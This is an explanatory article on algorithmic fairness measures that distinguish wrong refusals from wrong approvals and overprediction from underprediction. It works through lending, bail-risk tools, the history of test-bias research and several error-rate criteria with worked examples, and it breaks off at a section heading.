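# Fairness measures that depend on the direction of prediction errors

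## Predictions, decisions and the two directions of error

Banks, courts and other institutions use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan or who is released before trial. The model predicts how a person will behave, and it can be wrong in two directions. It can predict a bad outcome for someone who would have done well, or a good outcome for someone who would have done badly. A fairness measure is a statistic that compares a model's performance across groups, usually defined by race, sex or age. Some fairness measures count all errors together, while others count each direction separately.

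The two mistakes hurt people in different ways. An applicant whom the bank wrongly turns down goes without the loan, and a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble waits for trial in jail. A wrong approval mostly costs the bank money, but it can also hurt the borrower. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2020) that a loan someone cannot repay can damage their credit score. A defendant who is wrongly released may commit a crime against someone. Two groups can therefore have the same number of mistakes but be affected very differently, if the mix of the two kinds differs between them.

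### From a score to a decision

A model of this kind usually produces a score for each person, and the decision depends on whether that score is above or below a chosen threshold.

In lending, a high score favors the applicant. The main US credit scores run from 300 to 850, and the risk of default falls as the score rises, as Haughwout, Lee and colleagues explain in *Methodology Update* (2026). The lender approves people who score above a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) works through a case using 301,536 credit scores from 2003. A person counted as in default if they left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, 82% of people did not default.

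Suppose a lender breaks even at exactly that point. If a repaid loan earns *g* and a default loses *l*, a person with repayment chance *p* is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* to the lender. Setting this to zero at *p* = 0.82 gives *l*/*g* = 82/18, or about 4.6. A lender who cuts at 620 is behaving as if one wrong approval costs as much as four or five wrong refusals, whether or not anybody at the bank has done the sum. (The figure is illustrative. The chance of default on one particular new loan at that score was nearer 2%, and Hardt and colleagues used the broader definition because it shows the differences between fairness measures more clearly.)

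Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, used to require a minimum credit score of 620 in its automated underwriting system. It dropped the requirement in November 2025, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score for loans* (2025). Fannie Mae still uses a threshold, which its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* describes as a minimum standard on the company's own estimate of risk.

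Bail decisions use the same arithmetic, except that a high score now means high risk. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) let *p* stand for the chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released. Detaining that defendant prevents *p* crimes on average but has a cost *c*, between 0 and 1, measured in units of crime prevented. The net benefit of detention is *p* − *c*, so the rule is to detain whenever *p* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.2, a wrong detention loses 0.2 and a wrong release loses 0.8, so a wrong release counts four times as much. They proved that when only net benefit matters, the best rule applies the same *c* to every defendant, whatever their group.

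Actual courts are more complicated than this. US jurisdictions use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, explains that the PSA predicts whether a person will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a new violent offense. It bases these predictions on nine facts about the person, such as age, pending charges and past missed hearings. The first two predictions are scores from 1 to 6, where a lower score means a lower risk. The third is a flag that is either present or absent.

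No score on those scales corresponds to detention. Each jurisdiction draws up a grid that matches scores to levels of release conditions, and under APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* the judge uses the grid only after deciding to release the defendant. APPR leaves detention out because the law reserves that decision for a judge after a hearing. The grid still has several thresholds. In the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a defendant with a score of 3 for missed court falls under release level 1 with an arrest score of 4, level 2 with a 5 and level 3 with a 6. The choice between release and detention in much of the research is therefore a simplification. A choice between approving and denying a loan is a similar one, since a bank can also offer a longer loan or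 a different interest rate. These simplifications are still useful for seeing how errors work.

### The four cells

With two possible decisions and two possible results, a case can turn out in four ways. The lender can approve someone who would repay (a right approval) or refuse that person (a wrong refusal). It can also approve someone who would default (a wrong approval) or refuse that person (a right refusal). Statisticians call a table of these four outcomes a confusion matrix.

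Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, it approves 720 of the 800 who would repay and 60 of the 200 who would default. In group B, it approves 480 of the 600 who would repay and 20 of the 400 who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right approvals (would repay, approved) | 720 | 480 |
| Wrong refusals (would repay, refused) | 80 | 120 |
| Wrong approvals (would default, approved) | 60 | 20 |
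| Right refusals (would default, refused) | 140 | 380 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The example assumes knowledge that no real lender has, since nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who would have the good result, which is the behaviour the institution hopes for, such as repaying a loan, or coming to court and avoiding a new arrest. Here the base rate is 80% in A and 60% in B. It describes the applicants, so it doesn't depend on how the lender makes decisions. Real groups often have different base rates. In the Florida data behind the dispute over COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* gives two-year rearrest rates of 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the base rates of the good result are 48% and 61%. Such figures depend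 on what the authorities record. An arrest is an imperfect measure of crime, and if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded base rate will be too low.

Group A has 80 wrong refusals and 60 wrong approvals, and group B has 120 and 20. That makes 140 mistakes per 1,000 people in each group, so accuracy is 86% in both and the model passes the test that Mitchell and colleagues call equal accuracy. They tie that test to the condition that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If they are, the two groups need no further comparison. If they aren't, the equal accuracy is little more than a coincidence, because B's 40 extra wrong refusals are offset by A's 40 extra wrong approvals.

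If a wrong approval costs the break-even lender 82/18 units and a wrong refusal costs 1, the errors in group A cost about 353 units and those in group B about 211. The lender would therefore be more concerned about group A, while a creditworthy applicant would worry about being in group B.

### The favourable outcome and the positive class

Most of the literature instead calls the four cells true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. These names depend on which result the software codes as 1, which is called the positive class whether or not that result is desirable.

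Bail research usually codes the bad result as 1. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a 1 to defendants who would commit a violent crime if released, so a false positive is a person jailed who would not have committed one. Lending examples often code the good result as 1. Hardt and colleagues do this with repayment, which they call the "advantaged" outcome, and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a 1 to people who do not default. A false positive is then a loan to someone who fails to repay. Mitchell and colleagues use both conventions. They code rearrest and detention as 1 for bail, and repayment and approval as 1 for loans, so in both settings a decision is correct when its code matches the code of the result.

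| | Lending, with repayment and approval as 1 | Bail, with rearrest and detention as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right approval or release | True positive | True negative |
| Wrong refusal or detention | False negative | False positive |
| Wrong approval or release | False positive | False negative |
| Right refusal or detention | True negative | True positive |

"False positive" can therefore refer to opposite mistakes in a bail paper and a lending paper. Even within lending, there is no fixed rule for which outcome is coded as 1. Stanford MS&E 125 lists "did the borrower default?" as an example of an outcome to predict. Hardt and colleagues also give "default on loan" as an example of an outcome, but later code repayment as 1.

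The favourable outcome is the decision that the affected person wants, such as release or a loan, and it stays the same however a programmer codes the data. It differs from the good result, which is something the person does, but published definitions tend to blur this distinction. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, defines a "favorable label" as one that corresponds to an advantage for the recipient, and gives the examples of getting a loan, getting a job and not being arrested. A lender or an employer decides the first two, while the third is closer to what a bail model tries to predict.

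AIF360's documentation also shows how easily the positive class can be confused with the favourable outcome. Its general entry for yes-or-no data explains "favorable" as "positive" and sets it to 1 by default. In the COMPAS data, however, 1 means reoffending and 0 is marked as favourable. In the German credit data, 1 means good credit and 2 means bad credit. The software handles all three codings if the user specifies which value is favourable, but a user who assumes it is always 1 will treat reoffending as the favourable outcome in the COMPAS data.

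Reports also vary in whether they describe the same defendants and facts in terms of failure or success. The PSA's developers built it to predict failures, but APPR's *Promoting Success* advises courts to express the scores as a likelihood of success. The Calaveras grid does so, showing an arrest score of 1 as a 91% chance of staying arrest-free and a score of 6 as a 47% chance. In New Mexico, the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review July 2017 to March 2022* reports both the rate of missed court dates and its inverse, the appearance rate.

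The prediction alone also does not determine which decision is favourable. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a project in which a large US city predicted who would reoffend within six months and offered preventive help to the 150 people at highest risk, which made the 150th-highest score the threshold. Reoffending was the positive class and a bad outcome, but a high score brought help, so a person at real risk would want to be on the list. If the city had used the same scores to choose whom to detain, no one would have wanted to be on it.

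### Two senses of direction

"The direction of an error" can mean two things, and discussions of fairness slide between them.

A prediction can be wrong by being too low or too high. It is natural to define these directions by the good result, so a wrong refusal is a low error and a wrong approval is a high error. A score underpredicts for a group if, on average, it predicts less of the good result than actually occurs. A bail tool that overestimates a group's risk is therefore underpredicting. In the worked example, the lender makes 80 low errors and 60 high errors in group A, and 120 low errors and 20 high errors in group B. Considered separately, it is too pessimistic about both groups, and far more so about B.

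The other sense is which group has more of a given error. The answer can differ between the two types of error, as it does here, where B has more of the wrong refusals and A has more of the wrong approvals. If the two groups' results were swapped, A would have the 120 wrong refusals and B would have more of the wrong approvals, but the lender's errors overall would still lean towards refusal.

A fairness test can separate low errors from high ones without taking account of which group is worse off, or the reverse. Saleiro and colleagues divide one group's rate by a reference group's and accept any ratio within a band such as 0.8 to 1.25. They apply this to error rates of either kind, so a user can test the low errors alone, but the result is the same whichever group is worse off. The "80% rule" from US discrimination law, in the form that Hardt and colleagues discuss, does depend on which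 group is worse off. It compares approval rates without considering who would have repaid, and it is violated only when the protected group's rate is 80% or less of the other group's. The lender in the example approves 50% of B and 78% of A, a ratio of 0.64. If B is the protected group, the lender fails both tests. If A is the protected group, the ratio is 1.56, and the lender fails only the test from Saleiro and colleagues.

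## Overprediction and underprediction in scores

A score can tend to overpredict or underpredict outcomes even before anyone applies a threshold to it. Researchers first measured this in educational testing. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, people began to ask whether admission and hiring tests broke the law.

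### Cleary's definition of test bias

T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at Educational Testing Service, proposed a statistical definition of bias in *Test Bias* (1966). She called a test biased for members of a subgroup if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for them, for example when predicting college grades or job performance. Errors in either direction count as bias, but she added that the definition may suggest unfairness, particularly when the prediction is "too low" (quoted in Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*).

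To check a test in this way, a researcher plots students' scores against their later grades and draws the straight line that best fits all the students together. This common regression line gives a predicted grade for any score. For each student in a group, the researcher subtracts the actual grade from the predicted one, then averages the differences to get the group's mean signed error. The test underpredicts for that group if the average is below zero and overpredicts if it is above zero.

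A test has no bias in Cleary's sense if each group's own best-fitting line coincides with the common one. Otherwise the lines differ in height (the intercept), steepness (the slope), or both. A group whose line is lower than the common one by the same amount everywhere will do worse than predicted at every score. Lines with different slopes may cross, and then the test can overpredict for a group at high scores and underpredict for the same group at low scores, a pattern that the group's average error would hide.

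Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges that had both Black and white students. The information on race came from an admissions office, an NAACP list, and class photographs. At the two eastern colleges, the regression lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third college, in the southwest, they did, and the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Researchers usually trace the method to the later journal article, Cleary (1968). US professional standards for testing still define predictive bias by differences between regression lines.

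### The overprediction finding

Later studies mostly repeated the result from the southwestern college. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) describes a consensus, then about forty years old, that tests either predict equally well for all groups or overpredict for ethnic minorities. The consensus is based on studies of admission and employment tests in the United States, the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa. One of the largest data sets since then covers more than 475,000 students who entered US colleges between 2006 and 2008. Mattern and Patterson analyzed it and again found that Black students earned lower grades than the common line predicted, according to *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2024).

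The pattern does not extend to every group that has faced discrimination. According to *An investigation of ethnic and gender intercept bias in the SAT's prediction*, the SAT typically underpredicts women's college grades relative to men's by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It often underpredicts Asian American students' grades by a similar amount.

Overprediction helps an applicant because the college expects better work than the applicant will deliver. Many psychologists therefore took overprediction for minority applicants as evidence that tests do not harm them, or even favour them. That inference is weaker than it looks, because an imperfect test can overpredict the performance of a lower-scoring group while also giving its members lower scores than they deserve.

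### How noise produces errors in both directions

Suppose group A has higher average scores and higher average results than group B. Let D_S be A's lead in average score and D_Y its lead in average result, both measured in within-group standard deviations. Assume that score and result are linearly related within each group, with the same correlation *r* in both.

Someone who scores one unit above their group's average will typically do only *r* units better than that average, because part of a high score is luck or reflects things that don't affect the result. Now compare a person from A with a person from B who has the same score. The person from B is D_S units further above their own group's average, which is worth *r* × D_S in results. The groups started D_Y apart, so A's remaining lead is:

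result gap at equal scores = D_Y − *r* D_S

A correlation has no direction, so the same steps work with scores and results exchanged. Among people who have the same result, A's lead in scores is:

score gap at equal results = D_S − *r* D_Y

If both gaps are 1 and *r* is 0.6, each formula gives 0.4. If group A's average score and average result are both 0, and group B's are both −1, then students who score 0 have an average result of 0 in A and −0.4 in B. Students whose result is 0 have an average score of 0 in A and −0.4 in B. Group B therefore does worse than its scores predict, but also gets lower scores than A at equal results.

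A college that used A's line for everyone would overpredict for B by 0.4. A common line would make errors for both groups. If the groups are the same size, its slope is 0.68, and on average it overpredicts by 0.16 for B and underpredicts by 0.16 for A.

Someone who believes the test favours B can correctly point to B's lower results at equal scores, and someone who believes it harms B can correctly point, in the same data, to B's lower scores at equal results. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) makes this point about the overprediction literature, noting that researchers who predicted test scores from later performance, instead of the reverse, might well find the same tests biased against the minority group.

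Fairness researchers call the two conditions calibration and balance. Under calibration, people with the same score do equally well on average, whatever their group, so the result gap at equal scores is zero. Under balance, people with the same actual result receive the same average score, whatever their group, so the score gap at equal results is zero. A test designer could achieve either one alone. With D_Y at 1 and *r* at 0.6, a score gap of 1.67 gives calibration but leaves B 1.07 behind in scores at equal results. A score gap of 0.6 gives balance but leaves B 0.64 behind in results at equal scores. The test can have both only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal average results. Richard Darlington had already written the two conditions as correlations in 1971, in work that Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, and his versions also coincide only in those two cases.

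This result is awkward for Cleary's definition, because the groups differ by only 1 in results, but an imperfect test passes only if it separates them by considerably more, in this case 1.67. Borsboom and colleagues, drawing on work by Roger Millsap, point out that when groups differ in average ability, a test designer can remove the overprediction by adding questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group. They conclude that psychologists should prefer a different standard, under which people with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of test scores. Cleary's check is still relevant to admissions officers, who have to predict applicants' grades from their scores, but it can't establish on its own that a test treats a group well.

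The first formula also implies that overprediction should shrink as a test predicts more accurately. At *r* = 0.9, with both gaps still at 1, it falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The data from 30 law schools in *Group differentiated prediction* fit this pattern. Overprediction for Black students was smaller at the schools where the equations predicted white students' performance more accurately.

The algebra applies beyond education to any noisy score, including credit scores, when groups differ in their averages. For risk tools, the labels are often reversed. For example, reviewers of PATTERN, which US federal prisons use, write "overprediction" when it predicts too much reoffending.

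### The dispute over the method

Aguinis and colleagues accept Cleary's definition of bias but argue that the usual test for it indicates intercept differences that may not exist and misses real slope differences.

The first complaint is that noise in the test can look like bias. Suppose that true ability predicts results identically in both groups, with half a unit of result for each unit of ability, and that group A averages one unit higher in ability than group B. A perfect test would show no bias. Now suppose that the test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores within a group reflects real differences in ability. Aguinis and Culpepper's formulas imply that the slope drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The groups' average results still differ by 0.5, but a score gap of 1 now accounts for only 0.4 of that difference, and the remaining 0.1 looks like overprediction for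 B.

Under similar conditions, with a minority group making up 20% of the sample, Aguinis and colleagues calculated how often a researcher would report an intercept difference when the true difference was zero. The nominal rate is 5%, but the calculated rate rose with sample size, from 11.7% with 250 people to 45.8% with 1,500.

Whether these are false alarms depends on the claim. In the example, "this test favours group B" would be false as a claim about ability and results. But the college sees only the noisy score, not true ability, and at any given score students from B will do slightly worse than those from A. A college that ignores this overprediction will make errors. However, the overprediction does not show that the test gave B an undeserved advantage, since people of equal ability got equal scores on average.

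The second complaint is about sample size. An earlier study by Rotundo and Sackett found no slope differences among 17,020 white and 1,212 African American workers. Aguinis and colleagues estimated that the study had about a 10% chance of detecting a slope difference as large as the one in its data; researchers normally aim for 80%. They also estimated that, with a small slope difference, using a common line would lead an employer to wrongly reject about 250 of the 1,212 African American workers. In a second, larger comparison from the same study, the direction reversed, and the employer would wrongly accept about 1,134 of 6,296 African Americans and wrongly reject about 2,451 white workers. These estimates depend on assumed values for the quality of the tests and the performance ratings, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but the change of direction within a single study is more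 informative.

The argument has continued, and Aguinis and Culpepper, who take part in it, give a history. Berry and colleagues concluded in 2020 that cognitive tests often underpredict Hispanic applicants' job performance. Berry's 2023 paper with Sackett and Zhang used 119 studies of a US government aptitude test and found overprediction instead. The results differed partly because of a correction for the fact that employers' data cover only the people they hired. In 2022 Dahlke and Sackett defended the older view that bias is small and consists of overprediction for underrepresented groups.

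Aguinis and Culpepper then returned to the College Board data. They compared a single common line with lines that differed only in intercept and lines that differed in both intercept and slope. Lines that differed in both fitted best in all 247 samples of Black and white students and all 264 samples of Latino and white students. This is good evidence that the lines differ, but it does not establish how large the errors are or which group benefits at a given score. Overprediction of Black students' college grades is the firmer finding because it has appeared in large data sets as well as small ones, while the direction of the error for Hispanic job applicants is still in doubt.

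The causes are also unsettled. The law school data showed that a college can create overprediction by selecting students on qualities that the regression leaves out. Differences between high schools may also explain part of the apparent difference between races. Mbekeani and Koretz suggest in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* that Black and Hispanic students may fall short of predictions partly because they attended schools whose graduates, regardless of race, do worse in college than their test scores predict.

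### Four measures from recommender systems

Machine-learning researchers returned to signed errors in work on recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a film or a course. In *Beyond Parity*, Yao and Huang (2017) worried that such a system might underestimate women's interest in computer science courses, because few women take them and the system has little data on the women who would enjoy them. They proposed four measures, each comparing a disadvantaged group with an advantaged one.

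For each item, let e_A and e_B be the mean signed errors for groups A and B, where a group's mean signed error is its average prediction minus its average actual rating. Each measure combines e_A and e_B for each item and then averages the results over all items. In the formulas below, abs(*x*) is the absolute value of *x*, and max(0, *x*) replaces any negative *x* with zero.

A lender has only one "item", repayment. The table uses the base rates from the earlier lending example (80% for A and 60% for B) and gives the four measures for three sets of average predictions.

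| Measure | Formula for one item | B 0.50, A 0.78 | B 0.50, A 0.90 | B 0.58, A 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value unfairness | abs(e_B − e_A) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Absolute unfairness | abs(abs(e_B) − abs(e_A)) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Underestimation unfairness | abs(max(0, −e_B) − max(0, −e_A)) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Overestimation unfairness | abs(max(0, e_B) − max(0, e_A)) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

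With predictions of 0.50 for B and 0.78 for A, the lender underestimates B by 0.10 and A by 0.02. If A's prediction rises to 0.90, the lender overestimates A by 0.10 and still underestimates B by 0.10. Most people would say that this worsens B's position relative to A, and value unfairness rises from 0.08 to 0.20. But absolute unfairness falls to 0, because both errors are now the same size.

The formulas imply that value unfairness always equals the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness, as each column shows, and that absolute unfairness never exceeds value unfairness. Yao and Huang contradict the second relationship when they describe a case in which predictions for women are off by 2 points in either direction and those for men are within 1 point. They say that absolute unfairness would then be high while value unfairness might be low. That would be true if their measure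 took the size of each person's error before averaging, but it averages over the group first, so opposite errors on the same course cancel.

### What happened when they trained on the measures

Yao and Huang added each measure to a recommender's training objective as a penalty, so that training would minimize it along with the ordinary prediction error. They began with artificial data on 400 students and 300 courses, with ratings of either −1 or +1. A fifth of the women liked science and technology courses, compared with four-fifths of the men, and how often students rated courses depended on the kind of student and the kind of course. The ratings accurately reflected the students' preferences, and the unfairness came entirely from who was in the data and which courses they had rated.

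| Penalty in training (artificial data) | Prediction error | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 |
| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 |

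Every penalty reduced the measure it targeted, and ordinary prediction error fell too. However, penalising absolute unfairness raised underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.135, even though the other measures improved. The experiment did not isolate the reason, but the lending example suggests a possible one, since a system can reduce absolute unfairness by making its errors equal in size but opposite in direction. A team mainly concerned about students missing courses they would enjoy would have done better with no fairness penalty than with the absolute unfairness penalty.

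Penalising value unfairness worked better across the board. It even reduced overestimation unfairness by more than the penalty designed for that purpose, which makes sense if value unfairness is the sum of the two one-directional measures. (The published averages come close to that sum without always matching it, so the software may have calculated something slightly different from the printed formulas.)

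The effects on real data were much smaller. Yao and Huang used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings from 1 to 5, and compared 2,953 women and men on 1,006 films from five genres. Penalising value unfairness reduced it from 0.234 to 0.223, a fall of about 5%, compared with 62% on the artificial data. Underestimation unfairness again started at 0.107. Penalising absolute unfairness raised it only to 0.110, and penalising overestimation raised it to 0.112, which is weak evidence that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Prediction error barely changed in any version. The artificial data had severe imbalances by design, so the MovieLens figures are probably the better guide to what a penalty will achieve in practice.

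### What the averages conceal

All four measures end with an outer absolute value, so they do not show which group is worse off. In the last column of the lending table, the lender underrates A by 0.10 and B by 0.02. These errors are the reverse of those in the first column, yet every measure has the same value in both. Without the outer absolute value, underestimation unfairness would be +0.08 when B is worse off and −0.08 when A is. Yao and Huang had a reason to include it, since with many items, a disadvantage for women on one course would otherwise offset a disadvantage for men on another. A lender with a single outcome does not have this problem and can publish e_A and e_B.

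Errors can also cancel inside a group. Suppose the lender rates half of B's applicants 0.20 too low and the other half 0.20 too high. Then e_B is zero, and if e_A is also zero, all four measures are zero. The underrated half may still be refused loans as a result. Rates of wrong refusal and wrong approval avoid this problem because they count the two kinds of mistake separately.

Even when there is no such split, predictions for a group can have a mean signed error of zero and still fail badly on balance, because the mean signed error bears on calibration. In the earlier example of two groups with a result gap of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, a college that fits a separate line for each group has an average error of zero in both. But each line pulls predictions towards its own group's average, so among students who end up with the same grades, those from B had predictions 0.64 standard deviations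 lower than those from A. (The general formula for this difference is (1 − *r*²) D_Y.)

The same applies to a criterion that Calders and colleagues proposed for models that predict a number, such as an income or a credit limit. It requires the mean error to be equal across groups. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) calls it "balanced residuals", where a residual is the difference between a prediction and the actual result. The criterion is close to Cleary's idea from the 1960s, but it averages the errors over each whole group.

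### Comparing whole distributions of errors

A natural way to keep errors from cancelling is to compare all of a group's errors instead of their average. In *Error Parity Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) use a statistical test to check whether errors have the same distribution in every group. If the test rejects this, they reshuffle the group labels thousands of times to see whether the groups differ in their average error, their spread, or the shape of the distribution. The user can define an error as a plain difference or as an absolute difference, which drops the sign. Gursoy and Kakadiaris think absolute differences will rarely be the right choice, because overprediction and underprediction usually have different consequences.

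Their case study shows that the sign of an error is not always easy to interpret. They examined forecasts of new COVID-19 cases in US counties in 2021, from four models and a combination of models, and compared counties that were whiter than the national average with the rest. The combined forecast was too low by 10% on average in the whiter counties and by 6% in the others. For Facebook's model, the figures were 30% and 16%. A forecast that is too low could mean fewer medical resources for a county or looser restrictions, and they leave it to health experts to say which matters more. With at least 44,000 forecasts per model, the test can also detect differences too small to matter, and they concede that some of the differences in spread may be inconsequential.

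In *RISE*, Chen and Grant (2026) present an interactive display for models that predict a yes-or-no result. For each person, it subtracts the actual result (0 or 1) from the predicted probability. It then sorts these signed errors from lowest to highest and draws a curve for each group. The curves show how many people in each group had predictions far too low or far too high. The plot keeps the sign of each error, but a user has to check whether 1 stands for the good result or the bad one.

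The three summary numbers that accompany the plot do not preserve direction, because they take absolute differences between the groups' medians and between the points where the curves bend. Swapping the groups' medians, for example, leaves the median score unchanged. The numbers can also indicate very little disparity when a model is inaccurate. In a demonstration on driving data, one model had almost identical curves for both groups, with disparities of 0.017 and 0.001 at the bends, but an accuracy of 49%.

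The median error can be misleading when outcomes are yes-or-no. Suppose a lender gives everyone in A a repayment probability of 0.80 and everyone in B a probability of 0.60, and these match the base rates exactly. Both mean errors are zero. But most people in each group repay, and a person who repays always has a negative error, so the median errors are −0.20 for A and −0.40 for B, even though the lender doesn't underpredict either group's repayment rate.

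The Rank Graduation measure, from Atif and Giudici's *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), discards the sign of each applicant's error by taking its absolute value or square. It then ranks all applicants from the smallest error to the largest and tracks how each group's share of the total error builds up along the ranking. The measure is 1 if the resulting curves coincide, and lower the further apart they are. It needs no approval threshold and can reveal whether the largest errors are concentrated in one group, but it cannot distinguish pessimistic errors from optimistic ones. If groups A and B were the same size and had errors of the same magnitudes, the measure would be 1 even if predictions were too pessimistic for everyone in B and too optimistic for everyone in A.

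Atif and Giudici applied the measure to US mortgage records and rejected the hypothesis of equal treatment for all four types of model they trained. They coded a denied loan as 1 and an approved loan as 0, so the models were predicting lenders' past decisions. Restoring the sign of the errors would show whether a model predicted more denials for a group than lenders had issued, but not whether the denied applicants would have repaid.

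## Wrong refusals and wrong approvals in yes-or-no decisions

A yes-or-no decision is a cruder prediction than a score, but wrong approvals and wrong refusals can still cancel out in an average, as errors in scores can. Most fairness measures for decisions therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately and divide each count by the number of people in some relevant set. The choice of set can reverse the conclusion about which group is worse off.

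### Four rates from two kinds of mistake

An analyst can divide the number of wrong refusals by the number of "repayers" (applicants who would repay if they got the loan) or by the number of applicants the lender refused. Similarly, the analyst can divide the number of wrong approvals by the number of "defaulters" (applicants who would default if they got the loan) or by the number the lender approved. The table shows all four calculations for the two groups of 1,000 applicants from the earlier lending example.

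| Measure | Divides by | Group A | Group B | Usual name if repayment is coded 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal rate | All repayers | 80/800 = 10% | 120/600 = 20% | False negative rate |
| Wrong approval rate | All defaulters | 60/200 = 30% | 20/400 = 5% | False positive rate |
| Defaulters among the approved | All approved | 60/780 = 7.7% | 20/500 = 4.0% | False discovery rate |
| Repayers among the refused | All refused | 80/220 = 36.4% | 120/500 = 24.0% | False omission rate |

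The names in the last column swap in pairs if the software codes default as 1. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses names that do not depend on the coding. It calls the rates that divide by actual results "conditional procedure error" and the rates that divide by predictions "conditional use error", because someone using a risk tool knows the prediction but not yet the result.

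The wrong refusal rate shows B worse off, since the lender turns away B's repayers twice as often as A's, but the share of repayers among the refused shows A worse off, since a refusal in A is more likely to be a mistake. Both measures count the same refused repayers, 80 in A and 120 in B. They give opposite results because the lender refuses 220 applicants in A and 500 in B, which has twice as many defaulters, nearly all of whom the lender refuses. Suppose another 1,000 defaulters from B applied and the lender refused every one. The share of repayers among B's refusals would fall from 24% to 8%, but the wrong refusal rate would stay at 20% because B's repayers would be no more likely to get a loan.

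Each figure is still useful. A creditworthy applicant who wants to know the chance of an undeserved refusal needs the wrong refusal rate. A loan officer deciding whether refused applications deserve a second look needs the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) suggests that a pretrial tool might need equal false positive rates and a loan system equal false negative rates. Both are wrong refusal rates, because a positive usually means reoffending in pretrial decisions and repayment in lending. When acting on a positive prediction is expensive, as with treatment for a disease, the paper suggests measuring errors as a share of predictions rather than of actual outcomes.

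### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

A rate becomes a fairness criterion when someone requires it to be the same in every group. Hardt and colleagues proposed two such criteria. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, so wrong refusal rates must also be equal. The lender in the example fails this test because it approves 90% of A's repayers and 80% of B's. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. The lender approves 30% of these people in A and 5% in B, which is a larger gap.

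A lender that predicted perfectly would meet both criteria. It would fail demographic parity, which requires equal overall approval rates, because it would approve 80% of A and 60% of B. Hardt and colleagues count this in favour of their criteria.

They also showed how to meet the criteria without retraining the model. A lender whose model scores applicants can satisfy equal opportunity by setting a separate threshold for each group. It could lower B's threshold until it approved 540 of B's 600 repayers, or raise A's until it approved only 640 of A's 800. Both changes satisfy equal opportunity, but the second refuses 80 more repayers in A and helps nobody in B. A team that reports equal rates should therefore also report what those rates are.

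Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because lowering a threshold reduces wrong refusals but increases wrong approvals. The method of Hardt and colleagues may therefore have to make some decisions at random. Suppose the lender in the example can use only its original decisions and each applicant's group. At the break-even lender's costs, the cheapest rule that satisfies equalized odds refuses about 6% of the people it had approved in A, chosen at random, and approves about 25% of the people it had refused in B.

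| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 80 | 121 | 120 | 91 |
| Wrong approvals | 60 | 57 | 20 | 113 |
| Wrong refusal rate | 10% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Wrong approval rate | 30% | 28% | 5% | 28% |

Total mistakes rise from 280 to about 381, and most of the increase comes from loans to people in B who will default. A lender with full scores has more information and could probably do better.

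Software often reduces equalized odds to a single number. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, defines the toolkit's equalized odds difference as the larger of the two gaps between groups. In the example, the gaps are 10 percentage points for wrong refusals and 25 for wrong approvals, so the result is 0.25. It would still be 0.25 if the gap in wrong refusals were zero, or if the groups' error rates were swapped. Someone who mainly cares about wrong refusals has to calculate that gap separately.

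### Predictive parity and treatment equality

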